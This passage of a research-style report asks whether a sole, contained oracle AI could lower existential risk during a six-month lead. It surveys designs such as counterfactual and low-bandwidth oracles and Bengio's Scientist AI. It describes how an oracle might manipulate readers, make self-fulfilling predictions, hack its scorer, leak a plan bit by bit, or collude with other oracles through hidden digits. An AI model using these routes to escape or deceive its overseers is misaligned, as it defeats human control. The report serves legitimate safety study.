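# Could a single question-answering AI, held by one actor for six months, reduce existential risk?

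## The question and where it comes from

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that answers questions and affects the world only through people acting on its answers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself in pursuit of goals, for instance by running code or using tools. Most writing about oracles concerns systems far more capable than any person. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes a superintelligent system that cannot act in the world.

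The idea grew out of worries about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Many researchers expect alignment to be difficult in very capable systems, because the easiest way to reach a stated goal may be one that nobody wanted. In a powerful enough system, such a failure would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An oracle seems to offer a way around this difficulty, because the system's goals might matter less if it only answers questions and people make every decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, remarked in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that somebody came up with this plan every now and then. He had just argued that a superintelligence will look for routes to its goals other than the ones its designers had in mind, and he thought the oracle plan could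 still go wrong in many ways.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two kinds of agent. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world for some broad, long-range purpose. For example, an oracle asked how to get rid of malaria would return a plan, which health ministries may or may not carry out. A genie asked to get rid of malaria would do so itself, by whatever means it chose. A sovereign whose purpose is human health might start on malaria before anyone had mentioned it.

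The boundaries between the three are not strict. Someone who asks an oracle for the source code of an agent, and then runs the code, has an agent. An oracle can also be powerful without acting on the world itself. Bostrom notes that it might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to let the operator control the world's future.

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, is the longest early treatment of oracles. It defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and it reviews ways of controlling one. Some are physical, such as isolating the machine. Others restrict what the system knows, for example by keeping it inside a simulated world, or try to shape its goals. Armstrong and his co-authors are pessimistic about nearly all of these methods. They would always use the physical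 ones but don't think them sufficient, they warn against relying on a simulated world, and they find motivational control promising but poorly understood. They still recommend oracles over unrestricted AI. They argue that keeping an oracle contained and its answers accurate is a strictly simpler problem than making AI safe in general, and that more tools are available for it because many of the methods require the system to be in a box. They end by suggesting that superhuman AI may be survivable.

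All of this concerns one machine and the people around it. Other developers' work with similar machines plays no part in the conclusion.

### The exchange of January 2018

That gap came up in the comments under a blog post on a wider subject. In *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018), Ben Pace, one of the people then running LessWrong, explained how he chose what to work on to reduce existential risk ("x-risk"). He held that alignment is hard and accounts for most of the difference between a good and a bad outcome. He also expected people to stay unsure how far off general AI was until it was less than two years away, so he preferred plans that would work if it came soon. One rule of thumb he drew from this was to look for technical solutions before political or social ones. He thought humanity made more progress in engineering and mathematics than in political theory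 or international relations, though he admitted that he had nothing strong to back this up.

Kaj Sotala, who had written on catastrophic AI risk, replied that a person who thinks only about technical problems may fail to notice when a social problem would defeat a technical solution. He gave the example of oracles, where the debate had focused on whether anyone can confine a superintelligence that wants to escape, and on how to make it want to stay. Even if that work succeeds, he argued, other people will have their own systems and reasons to let them out, which he had catalogued in a paper. He cited Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, for the general point that somebody has to get developers to adopt a safe design as well as invent one. Sotala recognized that a careful group might try to avoid this problem by building an aligned superintelligence first and taking over the world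 with it. He thought this extremely risky, because a group in a race has no time to make its system safe, and avoiding the race is itself a social problem.

A commenter replied that the people Sotala had in mind already knew this. According to the commenter, everyone who had made a useful contribution on oracles, "without exception", recognised that the world ends if several organisations have one for a significant length of time. The commenter thought they were instead asking whether someone who had the only oracle for six months could "save the world rather than end it", but invited correction.

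Sotala went to the papers and could not find the question there. He named four:

- David Chalmers's philosophical analysis of the singularity (2010), which considers keeping an AI inside a simulated world
- Roman Yampolskiy's paper on confining AI (2012)
- *Thinking inside the box*
- a paper on containment by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016)

As far as he could see, all of them discussed only whether containment is feasible, which left the impression that successful containment would be enough. He had noticed the same thing in conversation. When a newcomer suggests putting the AI in a box, the usual reply is that nobody can box something smarter than themselves. Sometimes people also cite Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The conversation then turns to how far to trust those experiments.

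The commenter then put the claim more strongly, saying that everyone who had made useful advances on oracle safety believed the point of a safe oracle was to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly and use it to reach an aligned future. The commenter added that nobody could have written that in a serious academic journal in the 2010s, so the evidence would be in blogs and private letters. Sotala agreed that this was plausible, since the commenter was better placed to know what such researchers thought, but said it made him more frustrated because the public was still hearing the weaker argument. The commenter accepted the complaint and explained that researchers had not made the stronger argument publicly because a plan in which one project seizes a decisive advantage sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

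The exchange contains no letter, blog post or statement from a researcher to support this claim. It includes a request for counterexamples, but nobody produced one. The claim is also hard to refute because it covers only people whose work the commenter considered useful. That group included Armstrong but not Yampolskiy, who wrote or co-wrote two of the four papers on Sotala's list. Anyone can check Sotala's observation about the papers, but the only evidence for the commenter's observation about private opinions is the commenter's word.

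The public record contained a little more on this than the exchange suggests. Bostrom's remark about decisive strategic advantage had been in print since 2014, though only as one item in a list. Another reader of Pace's post pointed to a fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment. As that reader understood it, the institute wanted the first developers of advanced AI to use it to create other technologies that would bring the world into a safe period. So at least one organisation was willing to state a strategic aim to its donors, though for the first general AI systems and not for oracles in particular. It does not follow that oracle researchers as a group shared the aim, but the six-month question is a good one whether or not they did.

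Pessimism about politics also makes the question more compelling. If governments could forbid dangerous AI, nobody would need to find a way to use an oracle against the risk. One reader of the post expected a ban to work if governments enacted and enforced it, but thought that was politically impossible. Another thought a ban would be unenforceable because computers are cheap and everywhere, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs large plants that inspectors can find. That reader also thought a ban would leave the field to the people least concerned about ethics.

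### What the conditions do

The question grants its asker a good deal. The easiest way to see how much is to remove the conditions one at a time.

Sotala's objection applies in full unless the oracle is "sole", meaning that it is the only one of its level in existence and one actor has it. That actor, here called the holder, could be a company, a government or some other group. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1% chance each month of letting its system loose with disastrous results, independently of the others. One holder gets through six months safely with a probability of 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Five holders all get through three years safely with a probability of 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. The monthly risk per holder is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of holders and the length of time. Real holders would not be independent, because they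 would watch each other and hurry, which would presumably raise the monthly risk.

When only one actor has the AI, the outcome depends on who that actor is. One reader of Pace's post observed that a system aligned to a single group can still bring about a bad outcome if the group is bad enough, such as a suicide cult. Another pointed out that a technical solution makes one AI safe and leaves every other AI as it was. To spread the solution, the holder needs either politics, which Pace had advised people to avoid, or force. That reader argued that a holder who chose force would want its first AI to be a military one.

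An agent could do the whole job for its holder, which would be faster than using an oracle, but any fault in the agent's goals would directly affect the world. An oracle can affect the world only through a human who reads its answers. That reader can refuse to act, ask again or wait, but is also slow and open to persuasion, so an answer written to change the reader's mind is effectively an action. The word "oracle" describes only the channel, and the system behind it might have goals of its own but be able only to talk, or it might be a program that only predicts. *What are the risks of an oracle AI*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the second kind, a large model trained on many sorts of data to output the most likely next input. The asker wondered how such a system could go rogue.

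The commenter doesn't say "contained", but "oracle" implies it, since a system that has gained a network connection no longer acts only through its answers. Containment can fail because the system escapes or because somebody releases it. The papers on Sotala's list are mostly about escape, while his own objection was about other people releasing other systems. The question excludes those other people for six months, but the holder may also come under pressure to give the oracle tools and let it act on its own.

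The six months are the holder's lead, the time before a rival has a system of similar ability. The commenter gave no reason for the figure, which is best read as "not long". It limits how many questions the holder can ask, check and act on. Unless something changes in that time, the lead ends with several organisations holding such systems, a condition the commenter regarded as fatal. Other writers have imagined similar leads for other kinds of AI. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, which builds on a series by the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky, supposes a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special precautions before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. Its system is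 not an oracle, since it learns from human feedback on many kinds of task, but the setting is otherwise similar, and the commenter's six months are at the short end of Magma's range.

### Saving the world and ending it

On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who disclaimed any expertise replied to the question about rogue predictors by asking what you would do next with that oracle. The commenter said that whatever you do has to be useful enough to keep another company from building a general AI that destroys the world, without accidentally destroying the world itself. This is very nearly the six-month question, and the two conditions give a usable test for answering it.

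Saving the world here means that the oracle leaves existential risk from AI lower than it would otherwise have been, even after the lead ends and rivals catch up. Cures for diseases and a great deal of money would be welcome, but spending the six months on these alone would leave that risk unchanged. Ending the world means human extinction or anything comparably bad and permanent. It could result from an answer that does damage when people act on it, an agent that the holder builds from the oracle's instructions, or the holder's own use of its power. A permanent tyranny would count, even if it had stopped every other dangerous AI project.

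The commenter's wording offers only these two outcomes, but the practical choice is a matter of degree. Let R be the existential risk if nobody uses the oracle. Let q be the chance that using it brings on the catastrophe by itself. If it does not, let s be the chance that the plan works, and let R′ be the smaller risk that remains when it has worked. If the plan fails harmlessly, the risk goes back to R. The total risk with the oracle is then

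q + (1 − q) × [sR′ + (1 − s)R]

and using the oracle makes sense, on this measure, only if the total is below R. Put in some invented figures: R is 20%, R′ is 5% and s is one third. The bracket comes to 15%, and the oracle lowers the risk only if q is below about 6%. A holder who thought the plan more likely to succeed could accept a larger q. The formula is generous in one respect, since a failed attempt might alarm rivals into a race and leave the risk higher than R.

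The plan succeeds only if several things go right, and they can go wrong separately:

1. The oracle gives answers that inform its readers and do not manipulate them.
2. The holder can tell good answers from bad ones, including answers to problems that no person could have solved.
3. The holder asks for something that would lower existential risk if it worked, such as research on alignment or a way to stop others from building dangerous AI (a "pivotal act", in the field's phrase).
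4. The holder gets through the asking, the checking and the carrying out before the lead is over.
5. The situation left behind is safe, both from rivals who by then have similar systems and from the holder, who may have acquired a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 33%, the one third given above. Improving the odds of one step can also reduce the odds of another. Time spent checking answers uses up part of the six months. If the holder asks only for answers that are easy to check, those answers may not reduce the risk much. If it asks for something powerful enough to stop every rival, it will still have that power afterwards.

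## Designing an oracle with no reason to manipulate its readers

People act on the answers they get, as when they clear a harbour because of a storm forecast or have surgery because of a doctor's opinion. An oracle much more capable than its readers could choose its answers to influence what people do.

Whether an oracle would manipulate its readers depends on what earns it reward. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can earn more by modelling the world better, as its holder hopes. It can also earn more by persuading a reader to give it easier questions or control of the scoring machine, or by giving a prediction that makes itself come true. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs that remove the reward for manipulation, so that safety no longer depends on the readers' ability to resist it.

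### How well AI systems persuade people

Relying on readers to resist manipulation would be risky. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current AI systems with skilled and professional human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

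The AI systems were more persuasive than any group of humans tested, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
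|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The eight hours of coaching brought no statistically significant improvement, even though debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

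The AI was more persuasive because its replies were longer and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers attribute the advantage to the number of factual claims the AI could fit into a conversation, which fell from about 37 to about 12 under the restriction. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

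In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

These systems were instructed to persuade, so the results measure their ability to do it, not whether an oracle would have a reason to. The participants were also volunteers talking to a stranger, whereas a holder's staff would know they were reading a machine's answers and might be on their guard. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading gives the holder of an oracle little protection, because a reader needs to be convinced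 only long enough to connect the machine to a network.

The result on length is more encouraging, since it suggests that limiting an AI's output reduces its influence. But an AI confined to short, slow messages still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did, and the oracle considered in this report would be far more capable than any system in these experiments.

### Predictions that come true because people believe them

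An oracle can also influence the world without arguing for anything. A self-confirming prediction comes true because people read it and act on it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of an oracle whose stock market predictions everybody trusts. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

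A preference for accuracy can lead an oracle to choose a harmful self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if nobody hears anything alarming. If a trusted oracle publishes a probability above 10%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank's chance of failing rises to 99%. The holder scores the oracle by its squared error, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0. When a published probability p is correct, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for an answer of 2% and 0.0099 for an answer of 99%. The oracle therefore scores better by publishing 99% and causing the run, because the bank's fate is more certain with a run than without one.

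Rubi and Johannes worry that any oracle that takes the effects of its predictions into account could do this on a larger scale. They point out that life is chaotic, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones where everybody is dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

When an oracle's answers influence events, false answers can also score better than accurate ones. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20% plus 0.6 times whatever probability the oracle publishes. The only accurate prediction is 50%, since 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle publishes 0%, the true chance is 20% and the expected squared error is only 0.20. Squared error normally rewards honesty, but here the oracle gets a better score for an answer that is wrong by 20 percentage points.

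Predictions can also undermine themselves. A forecast of heavy traffic may lead so many drivers to take another route that the road stays clear. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) asks how likely the predictions of a recognised oracle with a large influence on markets would be to negate themselves rather than fulfil themselves. In either case, the holder of a powerful and trusted predictor cannot assume that its predictions will leave the future unchanged.

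### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke pessimistically assume that some possible answer would make the reader release the oracle, and that the oracle may be clever enough to find it. Once free, the oracle could set its own reward to any level. A design is good enough only if the oracle still has no reason to give that answer.

The counterfactual oracle meets this standard by earning reward only when no human reads its answer. One episode, meaning one run from the question to the reward, goes like this:

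1. The holder asks a question, and the oracle's answer goes into a sealed store.
2. A random device decides whether erasure happens. The chance might be 5%, and the oracle cannot predict the result.
3. If erasure happens, nobody reads the answer. The holder waits until the true outcome is known, and a simple program compares the stored answer with it and sets the reward.
4. If erasure does not happen, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle gets no reward for the episode whatever they do.

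In symbols, with R now standing for the oracle's reward,

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, and S is the scoring rule. I_E is 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it does not. S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster with no influence on the outcome gets its best expected score by reporting what it really expects. Squared error with a minus sign in front, S = −(F − o)², is one such rule. The expected reward is then

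−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²]

where E(F | E) is the expected value of F given that erasure happens, and Var(F | E) is its variance in that case. When erasure happens nobody has read the answer, so F cannot depend on it, and the variance is the same whatever the oracle says. The only term the oracle can change is the last one, which it makes as small as possible by answering o = E(F | E).

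In the bank example this answer is 2%. An answer of 99% would frighten the depositors only if they read it, and then the oracle's reward is zero. The answer that frees the system fails for the same reason. If people read it, the reward is zero even if the system escapes, and if they don't, the stored answer is a very bad forecast.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a version of the design for an oracle that receives no reward and only predicts the next item in a series of observations. A marker in the series records each erasure. To get a safe answer, the holder asks for the best prediction assuming the marker comes next. The condition for safety is that, given the marker, the oracle's prediction does not change the probability of any possible observation. The condition fails if information about the hidden answer leaks.

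Armstrong also suggests comparing the prediction made with the marker to the ordinary one made without it, because the gap between them shows how manipulative an answer could be. For the bank, the predictions might be 2% with the marker and 99% without, and the holder would take a gap that large as a warning that the question is dangerous. A program could measure the gap without showing anyone the ordinary prediction.

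The drawback of this safety is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. That does little harm when the holder wants a warning. If the oracle forecasts 10,000 deaths from an epidemic and the holder responds by preventing most of them, the forecast was useful even though it did not come true. Advice is harder to get. *Contest* (Armstrong 2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to the two designs, gives the example of a funder who wants to support the best of a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that, if the answer is erased unread, it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their work. It then asks which team the oracle expects to do best against a random rival. The promise has to be genuine, because the oracle is predicting what happens when the funder keeps it.

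### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that the holder fixes in advance. The text needed to persuade a reader to release the system is presumably long and unusual, so it will not appear in a list of ordinary options. The oracle is rewarded in episodes where people have read its answer, so every answer counts towards its training and the holder does not have to erase any.

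Armstrong illustrates this with the same funding problem. The oracle names a team, the funder picks another team at random, and the oracle gets its reward if the funder judges after a year that the named team did better than the random one. Naming one team out of a million takes about 20 bits, equivalent to the answers to about 20 yes-or-no questions.

A short list of allowed answers doesn't prevent self-confirming predictions. If the oracle in the bank example can answer only "fails" or "survives", and the public will read its answer, "fails" would be right 99% of the time and "survives" 98%. The oracle therefore still answers "fails", which destroys the bank. This design suits questions whose best answer is still the best after people have read it, a property called "top answer preserving". A question about which of 32 proofs is valid has this property, because readers' reactions can't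 make an invalid proof valid. The bank question lacks it, because "survives" is the better answer only if nobody reads the oracle's answer.

An oracle that picks from a list of options can still steer the outcome, even if the list looks safe. A commenter on the contest pointed out that an oracle expecting a hostile AI to arise and reward it could recommend whichever option lets that AI win. A future AI could influence the oracle in this way even if the oracle's answer were only one bit, such as a choice between two options.

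A patient oracle might also convey a long answer a little at a time. It could answer correctly for months to win trust, then use its yes-or-no answers to lead people through a plan they never see as a whole. The holder could also draw out a long answer by asking for a program and then repeatedly asking whether the next bit is a 1. Nobody has to ask such questions, and under the episodic rule, an oracle that is rewarded at the end of each episode and aims at nothing later has no reason in the first episode to start a plan that succeeds in the hundredth. This defence depends on the oracle having no later aims, and it does not stop a careless or malicious holder from extracting a program bit by bit.

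Splitting an answer between two oracles can restore their incentive to manipulate the reader. Suppose the holder wants ten bits and takes five from each of two machines. If the holder can check the first five before asking for the rest, it can reward and shut down the first machine and safely continue. But if it has to see both halves before it can judge either, each machine can supply half of a dangerous message and gain from the other's half. The design works best on problems that break into small questions, each of which the holder can check before asking the next.

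### What fits into six months

Both designs reduce what the holder gets from the oracle, and the six-month lead limits it further. A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased episodes. With one question a day for 180 days and an erasure rate of 5%, it would have nine such episodes on average. The chance of having none in the first 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Nine scored episodes give the oracle very little training and the holder very little evidence of how it behaves. Even if the oracle did well in all nine, its true failure rate could be as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Raising the erasure rate to 50% would give 90 scored episodes but hide half of the answers.

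A machine can answer thousands of questions a day, so the holder can collect more scored episodes by asking questions that resolve quickly. If 1,000 questions a day resolve by the next morning, such as those about prices or the results of automated tests, the same 5% yields 9,000 scored episodes in the six months. The holder can also train the system on historical data before the lead begins, but Rubi and Johannes caution that this may not produce the same oracle. The oracle's own predictions never affected the outcomes in old data, so those data cannot show whether it has learned to predict what will happen once its prediction is made or what would have happened without it. Training on erased episodes separates the two, but they describe it as expensive and slow.

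The questions that matter most take the longest to score. The funding question takes a year, so no episode of that kind would end within the six-month lead. A counterfactual oracle would still answer on the first day if erasure did not happen, but it would have had no practice on such questions, and the holder would be trusting it to carry over what it had learned on quicker ones. One such question would make a low-bandwidth oracle unavailable for the whole lead and another six months, because Armstrong requires that nobody ask it anything more before an episode ends. His rules for the contest allow the holder to estimate the outcome early. A panel could judge the two teams after a week, for example, but the oracle would then be predicting the panel's first impression of a project rather than the project's worth.

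Suppose each episode of the low-bandwidth oracle takes a week and the oracle chooses from a list of 32 options, so each answer carries 5 bits. Over 26 weeks it would give 130 bits, about as much as 16 characters of plain text. This limit protects the holder from a program sent piece by piece over many answers, since even a one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits and would take over 30 years to send. The answers could still be harmful, because 130 bits is enough to convey important information, such as a common type of encryption key that is 128 bits long.

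How useful 130 bits are depends on the list of options the oracle chooses from. If the quality of the options follows a bell curve, the best of 32 lies about two standard deviations above the average. The best of a million lies a little under five standard deviations above it, but identifying it takes 20 bits instead of 5. At 5 bits each, the holder would get 26 very well-informed choices. However long the list is, the oracle can only point to something that the holder's staff, or their other tools, have already thought of.

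Erasure also requires self-control from the holder, who has asked an important question, is short of time and may not see the answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again, perhaps in other words. The second answer then influences events, so the program scores the first answer against a world that an almost identical answer has helped to shape. This restores the incentive to make self-confirming predictions, even though the random device has worked perfectly. To avoid this, the holder must leave about nine of its 180 questions unanswered and must not ask closely related questions.

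### Why there must be only one

The same fault appears on a larger scale when somebody else also has an oracle. Erasing one oracle's answer removes that oracle's influence only if nobody else publishes much the same answer. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If the first oracle's answer is not self-confirming, the second predicts what will happen once people have read that answer, the first takes that prediction into account, and so on. The process stops only at a self-confirming prediction or when the computing power runs out.

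In the bank example, if a rival's oracle publishes 99%, the depositors run, so the holder's oracle is right to answer 99% even when erasure hides its answer. The rival's oracle can reason the same way about the holder's. Their answers would be consistent if both were 2% or both were 99%, and the scoring rule doesn't favour the harmless pair. The two oracles can therefore cause a run together, even though neither gains anything by frightening the depositors.

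Training leads to the same problem. A commenter on Dai's (2019) *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noted that several groups might have this idea independently. Unless they use the same random numbers in the same way, each oracle trains on episodes that the others' published answers have influenced, and the oracles eventually learn manipulative predictions from one another. If two holders each withheld answers in 5% of episodes, independently, both answers would be withheld in only 0.25% of episodes, or an expected 0.45 episodes in 180 days. A shared random device would bring that back up to nine episodes, but rivals would have to coordinate to use one, which is the social problem that Kaj Sotala accused the oracle literature of leaving out.

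So the oracle must be the sole one for technical as well as strategic reasons. This keeps the holder's machine safe to read, in addition to preventing rivals from doing harm with their own machines, as the previous section described. The requirement also limits which questions the holder can ask late in the lead. If a question from the fifth month takes two months to score, a rival's oracle may be publishing answers by the time the outcome is known, and the holder cannot be sure when that will start.

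Having only one oracle may not be enough if it is unsure whether others exist. Two counterfactual oracles could deliberately help each other. Each could hide, in the last digits of its answer, the design of an agent that would reward the other. A single oracle that suspected others existed might do the same without any contact with them. It would have to reason about what similar systems would do and act on the conclusion. Many oracles would not be built that way, but a holder would want to know whether theirs was before relying on it.

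Asking the oracle what would happen if it did not exist would not remove the loop, according to Rubi and Johannes. People in that world would still want their question answered and would build a replacement, whose answer the oracle would have to predict. Asking about a world in which nobody can build any oracle avoids this, but nobody knows how to train for it, since there is no way to arrange for some questions to be settled in such a world. The answers might also be less useful to the holder. A world without AI could still produce useful research on alignment, they say, but not good policies for delaying general AI, which may be what the holder most needs help with.

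### Whether training produces the oracle in the design

The formula R = I_E × S(F, o) describes what the holder rewards. The safety argument depends on the system aiming at exactly this, but modern AI systems get their aims from a training process that nobody fully controls. This was one of Dai's reasons for thinking that *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, by Armstrong and O'Rorke, went too far in calling both designs safe and useful.

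He was not hostile to the idea. His post explains that the counterfactual oracle, in machine-learning terms, is a system that keeps learning during use from a random selection of its own cases. Christiano had described the same method under another name in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. People work out the correct answer for a random subset of cases, which they choose only after the system has answered. The system cannot tell in advance which cases people will check, so if it does well on those, it should do equally well, on average, on the rest. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because the world changes after the training data is collected.

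Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected under Dai's post that a real computer calculates the score, and the oracle might be able to influence it. Making the computer hard to hack still leaves the holder with a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you", which is the old problem of keeping an AI in a box. Dai asked whether the risk would be much smaller if the answer sat untouched in memory until a very simple program compared it with the truth. Paul Christiano answered that the usual training method, which adjusts a system's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, would not train the system to hack the scorer. He thought the real question was whether training yields a system with the intended goal, a problem researchers call inner alignment.

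Dai then tried to specify the intended goal and found it surprisingly hard. A system that minimises the scoring machine's number will hack the machine if it can. A system that minimises the true distance between its answer and the outcome will leave the machine alone, but it could escape and change the outcome. The holder needs a system that minimises the true distance while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it is not. All three behave identically in every episode without hacking or escape, so the holder cannot distinguish them by their scores. Dai called the third "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

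Training also has to get the time horizon right. Both designs assume that the oracle aims only at its reward in the current episode, which researchers call myopia. An oracle without it could use an answer that people read to make later questions easier, then collect the reward the next time an answer is erased. Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment, thought this failure quite plausible, because systems that look further ahead may be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted it for counterfactual oracles. He argued that any internal setting that makes the oracle sacrifice its current score for a later one increases its current error, so training should keep turning that setting down. Hubinger answered that an artificial boundary between episodes does little to constrain a system whose actions in the real world carry over into the next one. Christiano thought that most training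 methods in use are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly, although this does not settle what the resulting system aims at.

Dai's argument seems stronger for the kind of short, separate questions that both designs prescribe. It gets weaker as the holder links questions into a research programme, as someone with six months would want to do. Rubi and Johannes take a position in between. They think it at least plausible that many ways of training an oracle produce myopia by default, but they know of no way to make myopia more likely. They consider a system that ignores the effects of its predictions altogether ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default.

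If training has gone wrong, random erasure protects the holder less than it seems to. The guarantee that Dai quotes from Christiano covers behaviour over many episodes, but in the pessimistic model, one bad answer is enough. A system that had some other goal and was willing to lose a little score could give a manipulative answer once. The chance that somebody would read it is 95% at an erasure rate of 5%, and still 50% at an erasure rate of 50%.

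## Using a predictor that has no goals of its own

Armstrong's two designs start with a system that seeks reward and set up the reward so that it gets none for manipulating people. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would rather not train a system to seek reward at all. His proposed Scientist AI would learn from a fixed body of evidence which statements are likely to be true. It could forecast the effects of its own answers if asked, but its training would not favour one effect over another.

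*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces unwanted goals in AI systems to two training methods. Imitating human writing may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning rewards a system for the effects of its outputs. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (what a system is able to do). Keeping an oracle in a box limits only its affordances. The paper proposes limiting the oracle's goals as well, while letting its intelligence grow.

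### From evidence to probabilities

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory counts in proportion to its probability given the data D:

P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | D)

The predictor weights each theory's forecast by the probability that the theory is true, then adds the results. Suppose the holder asks whether a laboratory procedure will cause a leak. Under one theory, which has a 70% probability, the risk is 0.1%. Under a competing theory, which has a 30% probability, it is 20%. The predictor's answer is about 6%. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 0.1%, and the holder would probably go ahead.

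Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and his co-authors point out that their training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the network closer to the right probabilities.

Most of the available evidence is text, and people write text to sell things, win arguments and deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes sorting the data before training. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code enter as facts. Everything else enters as a record that somebody made a claim, and the claim's truth is a hidden variable that the system estimates. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. If the predictor starts with a 50% probability that the product is safe, and the company would declare it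 safe 99% of the time when it is and 90% of the time when it is not, the declaration raises that probability only to about 52%. If an independent laboratory passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass then raises it to about 91%. A system trained to continue text, by contrast, would mainly learn what the company is likely to say next.

The predictor can answer immediately or take longer over a hard question. When it takes longer, another component suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, which the holder can read. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true before combining them.

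A surrounding program, the scaffold, decides whether to release the predictor's answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause any of the harms on a list, and how likely those harms are if it releases nothing. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. If the chance of harm without a release were 1%, the release would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The formal version of the test limits the logarithm of this odds ratio. A holder who wants to stop rival AI projects may find that answers to the most useful questions exceed the limit, and would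 then have to decide whether to raise it.

The 2025 and 2026 papers handle self-confirming predictions differently. The 2025 paper suggests predicting what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist or had no influence. Like the counterfactual oracle, this has the drawback of ignoring how people use the answer. In the 2026 paper, the predictor forecasts what would happen after the release of each possible answer, and the scaffold chooses among the answers that would come true. In the bank example above, both 2% and 99% would come true, and a rule that selects the safer outcome would choose 2%. People can inspect the code that makes this choice, but whoever writes the rule is choosing what happens to the bank.

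### What the safety argument assumes

Bengio and his colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that training never favours a version of the predictor because of the effects its answers have had or would have. Developers may not choose between versions by how well the forecasts turned out for users, or feed the results of using the predictor into the current training run. They may add those results to a larger dataset for a later run, so a holder who wants the predictor to learn from events during the six-month lead would have to train it again.

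The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still cause too much harm with the scaffold checking its answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

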